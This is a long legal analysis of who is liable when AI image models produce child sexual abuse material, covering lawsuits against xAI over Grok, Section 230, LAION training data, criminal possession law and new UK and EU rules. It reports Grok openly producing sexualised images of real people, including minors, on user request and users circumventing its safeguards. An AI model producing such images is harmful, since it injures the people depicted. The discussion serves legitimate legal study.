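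| Step in the argument | Support for it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse images of her were on X | Takedown requests, press investigations and criminal cases that she cites | The posts may date from a period when xAI was not collecting data |
| xAI copied those posts for training | Terms that treat posts on X as training material | X may have deleted the posts, or xAI may have filtered them out |
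| The copies helped train the model that makes images | xAI's statement that it trained its 2024 image model on billions of examples from the internet | xAI may have used the posts only for other models, or not at all |
| Grok's new images of her resulted from that training | The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's identification of her in AI-generated images on X | A user may have uploaded an old image and asked Grok to alter it |

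The argument is weakest where it infers the contents of the training set from the terms. A policy may permit training on public posts, but a developer may still filter what it collects, as Amazon did. xAI's records could show whether it did the same, and a hash check of its stored training data could show whether her images were there.

Her lawyers say that the Canadian Centre used digital fingerprints to identify her in the AI-generated images. The match presumably came from perceptual hashing, which would mean that the generated images closely resembled known ones. The model may have memorised those known images, or a user may have uploaded them. An upload is the simpler explanation, because Grok routinely edits images that users supply and image models reproduce few of their training images.

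However, memorisation is more plausible for images of her than for images of most people, because repetition in training data makes it more likely. She claims, according to CyberScoop, that police submissions to NCMEC have included hundreds of thousands of files from her abuse. That figure counts files police found on offenders' devices and accounts, so it doesn't measure how many copies xAI had. Logs of users' uploads, if xAI kept them, would be much better evidence.

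She also alleges that xAI trains Grok on its own output, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. An abusive image that Grok had made could then help it make others, as Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) explains. xAI would find it harder to blame the public web for images from its own servers, but she would still need evidence that these outputs entered a training set.

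She could still win her case even if her argument about training fails. If Grok altered old images of her that users had uploaded, her claim would resemble that of the Tennessee plaintiffs, and she could more easily prove who is in the pictures. The training claim matters more to survivors whose images were on X but who were never depicted by Grok, because they have no other complaint against the model.

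### xAI's answer and its suits against users

xAI's main public defence is that users are responsible. In January 2026 Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, and suggested that any fault lay with users. He was describing what he knew about Grok's output, and the remark does not address what was in its training data.

The company gave a fuller answer in November, after Oregon and Virginia sued. Musk had merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX in February. According to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, the company said that offenders had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had promptly tightened those safeguards. This defence is reasonable where a user disguised his requests, but much less convincing for the public posts of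 early January, when users openly asked Grok to undress people and it did so. If one man made 7,000 images from one photograph, the company also needs to explain why it did not stop him sooner.

Oregon accuses the company of breaking a consumer protection law by misrepresenting Grok's safety features. The state therefore does not have to trace any image to training data, and its case depends mostly on what the company told the public and what the company knew at the time.

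xAI has also gone to court to make users pay. On 14 July 2026, the same day that the Tennessee plaintiffs expanded their case, it sued a South Carolina man who was already facing criminal charges. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*, reports that the company wants damages and a permanent court order against him. xAI says he broke its terms of service and "designed misleading prompts", and calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). It relies on an indemnification clause, in which a user promises to cover the company's losses. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains that xAI wants him to pay for lawsuits that his alleged victims bring against it.

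The Irish Examiner reports that in late August xAI sued two users who were facing criminal charges and asked that they cover the costs of their victims' suits. *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (Schonauer, 2026) reports that one of the users xAI sued that month was an Arkansas photographer accused of making sexual images from pictures of his young clients. A family had already sued xAI over images connected with the same criminal investigation, as its lawyers at Potts Law Firm (2026) announced in July. xAI, the deployer, is asking the user to reimburse it for anything it has to pay the family.

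A company can reasonably blame a user who committed a crime with its product. The user may well deserve most of the blame, and the law of contribution lets wrongdoers divide liability among themselves. But an indemnity only moves a loss from xAI to the user. It does not reduce what a victim can claim from xAI, and the company will recover little from a user with no money. Courts are also often unwilling to enforce a promise to cover the consequences of someone else's deliberate wrongdoing, so the clause may fail if a victim proves that xAI acted knowingly.

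xAI must show, too, that its users agreed to the terms. In August 2026 a California federal judge refused to move a privacy lawsuit to Texas because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not display its terms conspicuously enough, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. That ruling concerned a clause about where people can sue, and a court in Texas need not follow it. But a user who never had fair notice of the terms could raise the same objection to the indemnity.

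### What courts required in the Apple and Twitter cases

Earlier cases against technology companies suggest two main legal defences for xAI. One is that it did not know about the particular images. The other is Section 230, a 1996 statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, but courts in California have applied it to civil suits under Masha's Law. Congress made an exception in 2018 for some sex trafficking claims, but plaintiffs have struggled to use it.

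Both defences succeeded in *Amy v. Apple*. Victims sued Apple over abuse images that its customers had stored in iCloud, its online storage service. Apple had announced in 2021 that it would check iCloud photographs for known CSAM, then dropped the plan. The plaintiffs lost their federal claim in October 2025 because Apple had not knowingly received or distributed the images. They lost their state claims in July 2026 because of Section 230.

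In May 2025, a judge had taken a similar view of knowledge in another case against Apple, *Doe v. Apple*. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *A Roundup of Recent Section 230 Decisions Involving Sex Abuse or CSAM*, quotes the court's finding that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Apple knew of the five specific videos sent to the victim. The judge found that deliberately avoiding knowledge was not enough on its own, and added that Section 230 would have blocked the Masha's Law claim anyway.

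This reasoning is a serious problem for the survivor who sued in August. A company that copies millions of posts for training without looking at them may know that some are probably illegal, but Apple knew the same about the files it stored. Her case would be stronger if X had matched one of her images against a list of known CSAM and xAI had then kept a copy for training. The Tennessee plaintiffs have a related problem, because no employee watches Grok make each picture. They can argue that xAI built the system that made the images and chose to allow sexual content, whereas Apple only stored what customers uploaded. A court would still have to accept that this amounts to knowledge of the images themselves.

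In *Doe v. Twitter*, decided in August 2025, Twitter had received complaints about specific sexual videos of two boys that someone had posted on the platform, but initially left them up. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 blocked claims over Twitter's failure to remove the posts and over search features that helped people find them. But it allowed a claim that Twitter had failed to report the videos promptly to NCMEC once it knew about them. That duty comes from knowing about CSAM, and a company can fulfil it without changing anything it publishes. The court also let the boys challenge the design of Twitter's system for reporting abuse.

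The new plaintiff with the 7,000 images may be able to use this ruling. According to Michigan Public, she alleges that xAI sent NCMEC one report about her relative in February 2026, left out all the AI-generated images, and did not give investigators his internet address when they asked. If this is true, xAI had noticed at least one of his requests. Her argument is weakened by the fact that the law does not require the missing details, and NCMEC has complained that many companies send incomplete reports as a result. And a bad report could make xAI responsible only for harm that a better one would have prevented, such as images he made or shared while police were still looking for him.

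### Is Grok's output someone else's content?

Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that another person provided. Apple and Twitter stored or displayed files that customers had uploaded, but Grok makes new ones, so a court must first decide who provided them. The law's definition of a provider includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information, so both a user and a company can count as providers of the same picture. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits of Section 230* (Miller, 2026) identified the Tennessee plaintiffs' lawsuit as a possible test case soon after they sued.

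Martin and colleagues argue that the picture is the model's own creation, because the user writes only a short request and the model carries out every step after that. They also point out that the photographs users uploaded were lawful, and that the pictures became illegal only when Grok changed them. The second point matters more, because courts often ask whether a company materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, and Grok added the sexual content that was missing from the girl's original photograph.

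xAI's description of Grok as a neutral tool points to the opposite argument. The user chooses the victim, supplies her photograph and asks for the illegal result, much as someone might with ordinary photo-editing software. In *Doe v. Webgroup Czech Republic* (2025), a California court held that pornography sites did not lose protection by offering standard features, such as search and advertising, that worked the same way for all videos. xAI could say that Grok likewise applies the same process to every request. It could add that a rule making it the author of everything Grok draws would expose it to lawsuits over millions of images that it never saw.

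Search features are a weak comparison because a search engine finds a video that already exists. Photo-editing software is a closer match, but its users traditionally decide where each change goes, while a Grok user can type a few words and leave the rest to the model. Goldman, who generally favours broad protection for online services, doubts that calling a feature "neutral" means anything, because all algorithms favour some results over others.

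Another case Goldman describes would help the plaintiffs more if other courts followed it. An Alabama federal court refused to protect Pornhub because the site had made thumbnails from videos, written tags for CSAM and helped match distributors with viewers. Goldman regards the decision as an outlier and thinks it is wrong. But a judge could rule against xAI without following it, by accepting that thumbnails and tags are part of publishing a user's video but holding that generating a whole new picture is not.

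The plaintiffs therefore have the better argument about output, at least where Grok turned an innocent photograph into CSAM. A court could find that Section 230 protects X when a user reposts an old abuse image, but not xAI when Grok makes a new one and posts it from its own account. Even without Section 230 protecting xAI, the plaintiffs would still have to prove knowledge for the federal claims and a defect or carelessness for the main state claims.

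A claim that a developer copied images into a training set should be easier to separate from publishing than a claim that a platform possessed them, provided that the plaintiff can prove the copying. In a large case over social media addiction, a California court refused to treat possession of CSAM separately from publishing. It reasoned that a platform could avoid possessing illegal uploads only by screening them first, which is a publisher's job. xAI could make the same argument about images stored on X's servers. But X can publish a post without copying it into a training set, and a developer can leave the post out of training without removing it from the site.

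Stability AI has a less natural claim to Section 230's protection because the plaintiffs complain about its own product, the model it released. Its better defences are that other people built the app and made the images, and that the weights left its control years earlier.

### Rulings on adult deepfakes, and who pays for absent parties

Adults cannot use Masha's Law for images of themselves as adults. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that a class action over such images began on 23 January 2026. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* reports that one of the four plaintiffs is a man, although news reports usually describe the plaintiffs as women. Three had posted ordinary photographs on X in early January and found sexualised versions that Grok had published. The fourth alleges that her father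 used Grok to alter childhood pictures of her.

xAI asked the court to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to send it to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. The company said that the three X users had clicked a "Got it" button on notices of new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had not shown which sign-up screens they saw, and that one of them had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later changes. On 28 September 2026 the judge refused to pause or transfer the case, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. He had already let the plaintiffs keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

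These rulings help the plaintiffs, because fewer people will sue over sexual images if they have to sue under their own names or travel to a court that the company picked. xAI has fought hard over the choice of court. Law360 reports that it filed a suit in Texas against one of its accusers for bringing her case in New York. But the judge decided procedural questions, not whether xAI is liable or how to divide fault between a trainer and a deployer.

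xAI has had other setbacks. In September a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's law on nudify tools, as Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, reports. King Law (2026), a firm looking for Grok clients, also lists a Dutch court order against the company from March. A claim in London's High Court raises the question of whether a developer must answer for what its users make.

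The expanded Tennessee case could force an American court to divide fault among those who supply the training data, train the model and run the app. The plaintiffs have sued Stability AI as the trainer of a model inside someone else's app, but they have not named the app's operator or LAION as defendants. A victim has practical reasons not to sue LAION, which is a foreign nonprofit with little money. The German lawsuit against LAION concerned only copyright.

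Leaving parties out can be expensive for a victim if California law governs the state claims. California holds each defendant responsible for all of a victim's economic losses, such as therapy bills, but only for its own share of noneconomic losses, such as distress. A jury can assign some of the fault to people who are not in court. Suppose a girl has $50,000 in therapy bills and a jury values her distress at $950,000. It puts 60% of the fault on the user, 30% on the app's operator and 10% on Stability AI. From Stability AI she could collect

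$50,000 + 10% × $950,000 = $145,000,

and she would have to find the user and the operator to recover the rest. California does not let defendants who acted intentionally limit their share in this way, so she would have a strong financial reason to prove that a company did more than act carelessly.

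## Criminal liability for holding the data or supplying the model

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess, receive or distribute CSAM. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a defendant must know both that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor. Someone who buys a second-hand laptop with an abuse image in a hidden folder therefore commits no crime until he learns of it. For a first offence, receiving or distributing CSAM carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession carries up to ten, or up to twenty if the image shows a child under 12.

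Someone who finds CSAM has a defence to a possession charge if they promptly destroy it or report it to the police, and show it to nobody else. But the defence covers only people with fewer than three images, so it would not help someone who found several hundred while training a model. Online services must report CSAM to NCMEC once they know about it, but federal law doesn't require them to search for it. A university laboratory that only trains models probably does not count as an online service, so it would have neither the duty to report nor the legal protection that comes with it.

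US courts treat *wilful blindness* as knowledge if a person believes a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. A courier who believes a parcel very probably contains drugs and asks the sender not to tell him is wilfully blind, but one who never thinks about its contents is at most careless, which is not enough for a conviction.

### Links, unseen files and warnings

A dataset builder that publishes links can argue in its defence that a link is not an image and that it did not know the links led to abuse images. In *United States v. Navrestad* (2008), the highest US military court held that a soldier who sent someone a link to stored abuse images had not distributed them. A civilian court need not follow that decision, and it might distinguish a link in a chat from a list of billions of links meant for automatic downloading. Prosecutors could also charge the builder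 with helping downloaders obtain the images. Lack of knowledge is a defence to both that charge and distribution. The public evidence shows that LAION's leaders foresaw the risk, but it does not show that they knew of a particular image.

A trainer cannot use the first defence, because it has the files, so its case depends on what it knew about them. Before the Stanford audit, most trainers could truthfully say that they had downloaded billions of pictures and looked at almost none. Wilful blindness would also be hard to prove, because a company that skips a scan to save time has not necessarily avoided the truth on purpose. An email in which a manager tells engineers not to scan because of what they might find would be much stronger evidence.

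The audit changed this in December 2023. Anyone who had read the news and still had a full copy of LAION-5B then knew that it very probably contained abuse images, though not which files they were. Courts could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough for knowing possession. A man who keeps a box of a thousand sealed envelopes after the police tell him that one contains an abuse photograph seems to possess it knowingly, even if he doesn't know which envelope it is in. But the court in *Amy v. Apple* found that a company did not knowingly receive or distribute particular images merely because it stored a huge collection that was likely to include some. That was a civil case about customers' files, whereas a trainer chooses its own data, so the box is the closer comparison.

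The excuse weakened further on 30 August 2024, when LAION published its cleaned dataset. A trainer could then compare its old download with the new list and delete everything LAION had removed, without opening a file or obtaining any fingerprints, and lose only about 1% of its pictures. A trainer that knew this and still kept the old files would have trouble explaining why.

British law is stricter than US law about unseen files. A US prosecutor must prove knowledge, but under Britain's Criminal Justice Act 1988, a person charged with possessing an indecent photograph of a child can avoid conviction by proving that he had not seen it and neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Anyone who still had the original data after the audit would find it difficult to prove that he had no cause for suspicion.

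### When a supplier becomes an accomplice

The supplier of a model may also face charges for what users do with it. In the United States, prosecutors would generally have to prove that the supplier meant to help the crime succeed. That could be true of someone who sells a model adapted for abuse, but it is unlikely to be true of the maker of a general image generator.

German law sets a lower threshold for criminal liability. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* uses invented scenarios to examine how that law would apply. Two computer scientists wrote a starting scenario and listed the features that could vary. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars then separately interpreted the relevant statutes for each variation. Where their answers differed, they settled the differences in joint discussions.

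In the starting scenario, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and uses it to make realistic CSAM. The developer applied state-of-the-art safeguards during training but has no control over the downloaded copy. The user is the main offender. The person legally responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding and abetting, but only if they acted with intent. Under German law a company cannot commit a crime, so the accused would be an individual, such as the head of the firm or the researcher who released the model.

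Intent is broader here than in everyday speech and includes *conditional intent*, where a person recognises that a crime may result and accepts it. Most of the variations matter because they make this acceptance easier or harder to prove.

| Change to the starting scenario | Effect on the person responsible for the model |
|---|---|
| Someone else modifies the model and releases it | Liability moves mainly to whoever modified it last, though the original developer may still face charges |
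| The model's stated purpose includes nudity | This helps to prove intent, and a stated purpose of making CSAM makes intent clear |
| The model makes only drawings or cartoons | Users who keep such pictures private commit no offence, but the supplier cannot know who will publish them |
| The model runs in an app or online service | The supplier may learn about abuse and then have to act on it |
| The terms of use forbid CSAM | The ban gives no protection and may show that the supplier foresaw the risk |
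| Safeguards are missing or out of date | This suggests that the supplier accepted the risk, so a conviction becomes possible |
| The service stores users' images | The supplier is not liable until he knows of illegal images, and then must remove them promptly |
| Users can share images through the service | A supplier who knows and allows it may be guilty of helping to distribute CSAM |
| The supplier sells users' prompts and images | A supplier who knows what they contain may be guilty of distribution as a main offender |
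| The supplier or server is abroad | German prosecutors may still be able to bring charges |

Safeguards matter most for liability, and it makes no difference whether the model is meant for furniture catalogues or for advertisements with people in them. If the safeguards reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates, the experts think a charge of aiding and abetting is unlikely.

The safeguards must be state of the art when the user gets access to the model, which for a downloadable model means the day of the download. A model released in 2022 with the best protections then available could therefore create a risk for its developer when someone downloads it in 2026. For this reason, the study warns researchers about permanent archives, where nobody can update or withdraw a model. For an online service, the test applies to each new request, but the operator can keep improving the filters.

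A supplier whose terms of use forbid abuse appears worse off than one who never mentions it, because the ban can be used as evidence that the supplier foresaw the abuse. The risk assessments that the EU's AI Act requires of some developers could have the same effect, since a careful assessment should identify CSAM as a danger. This probably matters little for large companies. Any technically competent supplier now knows that people misuse image generators, so a prosecutor can prove foresight even without a written ban. The dispute would be about whether the supplier relied on good safeguards or tolerated the abuse.

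Hosting a model rather than releasing it, as the study advises, also carries a legal risk. A host sees more of how the model is used, and a host that learns of abuse and does nothing is in a worse position than a developer that lost track of the model years ago. The advice still makes sense for a company that intends to act on what it learns.

These are the opinions of four experts, and the study says other German lawyers might disagree. It identifies no pending criminal case against an AI provider anywhere, but there is a precedent from 1998, when a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German business a suspended two-year sentence because the internet provider's customers could access CSAM. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but Germany did not give internet providers legal certainty until 2007. A prosecution of an AI developer might fail in the same way and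 still frighten the rest of the industry.

The study's scenarios all concern a model's output, and none covers a trainer with abuse images in its dataset, although the study lists clean training data among the safeguards. If conditional intent is also enough for a possession charge, a trainer that expected a few abuse images in its download and accepted them would be at greater risk in Germany than in the United States.

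### Whether a model contains its training images

Someone who trains a model on abuse images can delete the dataset but will want to keep the model. If the weights contain the images, everyone with a copy of the model has them too. Courts have not decided whether weights can contain CSAM. In November 2025, two courts ruled a week apart on similar questions about copyright and seem to have reached opposite answers.

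In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy. But it held that a copy must at some point have contained the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights, though learned from the pictures, had never contained them.

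In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German royalty society showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI replied that its models learn patterns and do not store texts, and that users were responsible for the output. The Munich regional court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that because the lyrics came out recognisably, they had to be fixed in the model in some form, even though they were spread across many numbers and could be read only with a computer. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the output because the simple prompts had contributed so little to it.

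The Munich and London rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that the model had memorised particular songs, while the London case proceeded on the basis that Stable Diffusion did not store the pictures. Extraction experiments suggest that both descriptions can be true of one model, which may hold near-copies of a few training images and nothing recognisable of the rest. If so, a court would have to decide image by image whether a model contains its training data, and the best evidence would be that the model reproduces the image.

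Criminal statutes give some support to the Munich approach. The US definition of a visual depiction includes stored data "which is capable of conversion into a visual image", and British law on indecent photographs has similar wording. Legislators presumably had ordinary image files in mind, but those files, like model weights, are numbers until software turns them into an image. A memorised abuse image that a short prompt can recover fits this wording fairly well.

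However, a very literal reading of the wording would turn almost every capable image generator into CSAM, because almost any of them can be made to produce a new abusive picture. A sensible limit would be to count only data from which someone can recover a particular existing image. Courts usually read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly, which also favours this limit.

Copyright rulings are a poor guide to the rest of a possession case. A company can infringe copyright by unknowingly making a copy, and it usually faces damages and an order to stop. Possession of CSAM generally requires knowledge and can lead to prison. Suppose a popular open-weight model has memorised one abuse image. Under the Munich reasoning, every hobbyist who has downloaded the model has a copy of the image, but hardly any of them would be guilty, because they do not know it is there. If the police then announced that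 the model contained the image, people who kept the model would lose that excuse.

Courts also disagree about the images that users make. In October 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled in *United States v. Anderegg* that the US Constitution protects a person who privately possesses AI-generated abuse images at home, if the images show no real person. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, describes the ruling as deliberately narrow and says Judge John Lee invited the Supreme Court to revisit the 1969 and 2002 precedents behind it. The ruling does not protect a trainer that holds photographs of real children, or a user who shares the images he makes.

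Training data could matter in later cases of this kind. In the 2002 precedent, the Supreme Court protected virtual images partly because nobody had abused a child to make them. A prosecutor could argue that this is no longer true if the model learned from photographs of abuse. The argument is morally strong, but the experiments make it hard to prove that those photographs contributed to any given picture, and a court might not accept their mere presence in the dataset as enough.

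### The British offence of making an abuse-image generator

Making or possessing AI-generated CSAM is already a crime in the United Kingdom. But a minister told the House of Lords in November 2025 that the specially adapted models offenders use to make it were still legal (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it will be a crime to build or modify a tool so that people can produce CSAM with it, or to have, supply or offer such a tool. The tool can be a program, a file or an online service, and the maximum sentence is five years.

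Because the offence depends on the model's purpose, it avoids the dispute over what weights contain. A model that offenders have adapted to imitate a known victim is illegal whether or not anyone can extract a photograph from it. The offence also applies if the person who adapted the model used only ordinary pictures of the child.

The offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* would rarely apply to the original trainer. A company that trained a general model on scraped data containing a few thousand abuse images did not make the model to produce more of them. The government goes further in its factsheet on the Act, promising that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". But the Act contains no such exemption, and courts will apply its wording rather than the factsheet's. A developer who built a model to produce abuse images would be guilty like anyone else. The harder case is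 a company that markets a tool for making sexual images, knows that many customers use it on pictures of children, and says that this was never its purpose.

The Act treats people along the chain differently:

- Someone who possesses or supplies a generator has a defence if he can prove that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. This defence does not apply to making or adapting one.
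- A website that hosts a user's model is not guilty if it did not know what the model was when the user uploaded it, and promptly removes it after finding out.
- A company can commit the offence, and so can a director or manager who consents to it or knowingly lets it happen.
- British nationals and companies can be guilty of acts committed abroad.

A model-sharing site can therefore wait for complaints before acting, but it cannot ignore them. The German experts take a similar view of stored images. A related offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers people who run or moderate an online service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. According to the factsheet, a provider whose service is misused without its knowledge would not be guilty.

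The offence had not taken effect by late August 2026, when the official text still marked it as prospective. The Act became law on 29 April, but its commencement section lets a minister choose when the main offence starts, and the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland set their own dates. The first group of provisions came into force on 29 June. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which describes those provisions for police forces, discusses tools for making fake intimate images but does not mention CSAM generators. In October the Home Office also issued police guidance on the intimate-image tools, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The guidance matters for adult victims because the CSAM offence does not cover images of them.

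### Who may look

Laws against possession also stop people from checking datasets and models, so Thiel's team had to rely on Microsoft and on Canadian analysts. The trade publication DIGIT reports that the risk of prosecution had also kept British developers from testing their models for CSAM.

In November 2025, the British government introduced a *testing defence* for tests involving CSAM, extreme pornography and nonconsensual intimate images (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). According to the factsheet, a minister will be able to permit suitable organisations to possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as finding out what the generators can do. DIGIT says the authorised testers would include charities and technology companies, which could examine models before release. The governments of Scotland and Northern Ireland asked for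 the defence to apply there too.

A researcher must get permission before testing a model, and one who tests without it still risks criminal liability. This restriction is sensible because an open exemption would give offenders an excuse. But it also lets ministers decide who can check the industry. If they approve only developers and a few close partners, the public will learn about a model's failures mainly from the company that made it. The defence is aimed at what models can produce, and would not obviously help an outsider who wants to search a training dataset.

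These limits excuse some failures to test more than others. It would be unfair to blame a US trainer for never prompting its model for CSAM, because the test itself could be a crime. But the trainer could still have run lawful substitute tests, such as checking whether the model draws children when asked for adults, or whether it will undress an adult in an uploaded photograph. Once the defence is available, a British company that could have obtained permission for a direct test but did not ask will have less of an excuse.

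The ban on viewing abuse images is a much weaker excuse for leaving them in a dataset, because hash matching, sexual-content scores and the exclusion of pornography sites all work without anyone looking at a picture. A small group may be unable to get the hash lists and deserves some allowance for that, but it can take the other two precautions without special access.

Criminal law gives companies a reason not to scan their training data for abuse images. Suppose two companies download the same dataset. One scans it, finds 50 abuse images, and now has to deal with them and with the models it has already trained. The other never scans, and can truthfully say that it knew of none. The second company took less care, but a US prosecutor would have more trouble proving that it knowingly possessed the images. The doctrine of wilful blindness solves this problem only if the prosecutor can prove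 that the company deliberately avoided finding out. Negligence law is better suited to the second company, because a civil court can ask what a reasonable trainer would have checked without having to decide what this company knew.

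## Laws and proposals that divide duties along the chain

In a negligence case, a court decides, often years later, what a careful trainer or deployer would have done. Legislators can settle more of this in advance by writing duties for each role. The European Union has gone furthest, with a ban on nudify apps that took effect on 2 December 2026 and new liability rules for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In the United States, Minnesota has a law against nudify tools, but the Senate bills that assign duties by role have not passed.

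### Product liability in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Claimants don't need to have bought or used the product, so someone whose photograph a stranger put through an app can claim against the app's maker.

Under the Directive, software is a product, whether it runs on a customer's phone or on the company's servers, and an AI developer counts as its manufacturer. Developers may still argue that a harmful picture is information, which is not a product. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* predicts that they will cite *Krone*, a case about a newspaper that printed mistaken health advice. The comparison is weak here because the victim complains that the software lacked safeguards, not that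 it gave her wrong information.

If an app's operator builds on another company's model, the operator is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own code. The company that trained the model is also liable if the model was a defective component that made the app defective. If both are liable, the victim can collect her whole loss from either company, and the companies can then divide it between themselves under national law. Neither can use its terms of service to limit what it owes her, and countries cannot cap the amount.

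The companies also owe the full amount when another person's act contributed to the harm. In the earlier example of a $1 million loss, a trainer or deployer with a defective product would have to pay the share of the user, who was 70% at fault.

The user's crime may still help a company at an earlier stage, when the court decides whether the product was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. Foreseeable use includes use that results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", according to one of the Directive's explanatory paragraphs. Making a fake nude image of a classmate is predictable but unlawful, so a company could argue that its product need not be safe against that use. But a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires, and EU law now requires safeguards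 against this kind of use.

### The ban on nudify apps

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those in medical devices, which do not usually include image generators. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban that applies to image generators. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

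The AI Act now bans marketing or using an AI system that makes realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

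According to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), a provider can break the CSAM ban by offering a system meant for making such material, or by offering one without adequate safeguards when CSAM is a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without significant technical changes. The law firm Freshfields lists refusal training, output controls and content filtering among the expected measures.

The ban therefore covers a general image service without filters as well as an app built for abuse. A company that released an open-weight model can argue that offenders had to retrain it first, but that argument fails if the model produced CSAM as released. The ban does not depend on what was in the training data, so a developer that trained on abuse images could comply if it blocks harmful output, and a developer with a clean dataset could break the ban if it has no safeguards.

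Enforcement has barely begun. The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still accessible in the EU. Many such sites operate from places where European regulators have little power.

In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) propose duties for the businesses that deepfake pornography sites depend on, including app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found the names of 50 members, 46 of them women, connected with deepfake pornography, although only eight had manipulated images live on the sites. For 22 members, a page about them linked directly to a tool for making such images. Payment companies and app stores have assets and offices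 in Europe, so duties on them would be easier to enforce than a fine on an anonymous operator.

A fine pays the victim nothing. But a breach of the ban could help her win damages under the product rules.

### What a victim must prove and what she can recover

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. That evidence could include training records, which outsiders usually lack. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

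The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Courts have not yet decided whether the AI Act's ban is such a rule, though its obvious purpose is to prevent harm to the people pictured. If she establishes a defect and her damage is of a kind typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

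These rules help much more with missing safeguards than with bad training data. The link between an app's missing filter and nude pictures of people who never agreed to them is easy to see. A victim who blames abuse images in the dataset would still have to show that those images probably contributed to the harm, and the experiments suggest that a model can often produce similar output without them. The company could also run its own retraining test to dispute the claim.

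Under the Directive, a victim can recover only for physical injury, property damage, lost data, and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A privacy violation or distress that falls short of illness is not enough on its own. A survivor whose images a company copied for training would therefore have no product claim unless learning about it made her ill. She could still sue under data protection or privacy law, which the Directive does not affect.

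Suppose a boy in Lyon uses a newly launched app in 2027 to make nude pictures of two classmates. One develops depression, spends €6,000 on therapy, and could receive €20,000 for her suffering under French law. If the app had no safeguards and the court applied the presumptions, she could collect €26,000 from its operator. She could collect the same sum from the trainer if the model was itself defective. The other girl is humiliated but does not become ill, so she receives nothing under these rules. If the operator had removed the trainer's filter before launch, the trainer could escape liability by showing that the removal caused the defect.

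According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the previous directive, from 1985. But a substantially modified product counts as new, so someone who substantially modifies an old open-weight model and puts it in a commercial app in 2027 will be liable as the manufacturer of the modified version.

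### Whether a nonprofit dataset builder is covered

LAION would almost certainly fall outside the Directive. A list of links and captions is information rather than software, and the Directive does not treat information as a product.

A claimant could argue that the dataset is a component of the model, because a component can be any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that goes into a product. But a model does not contain its training data, apart from the few pictures it memorises, and LAION's list only linked to the pictures. The argument is somewhat stronger for NudeNet, which included the pictures themselves.

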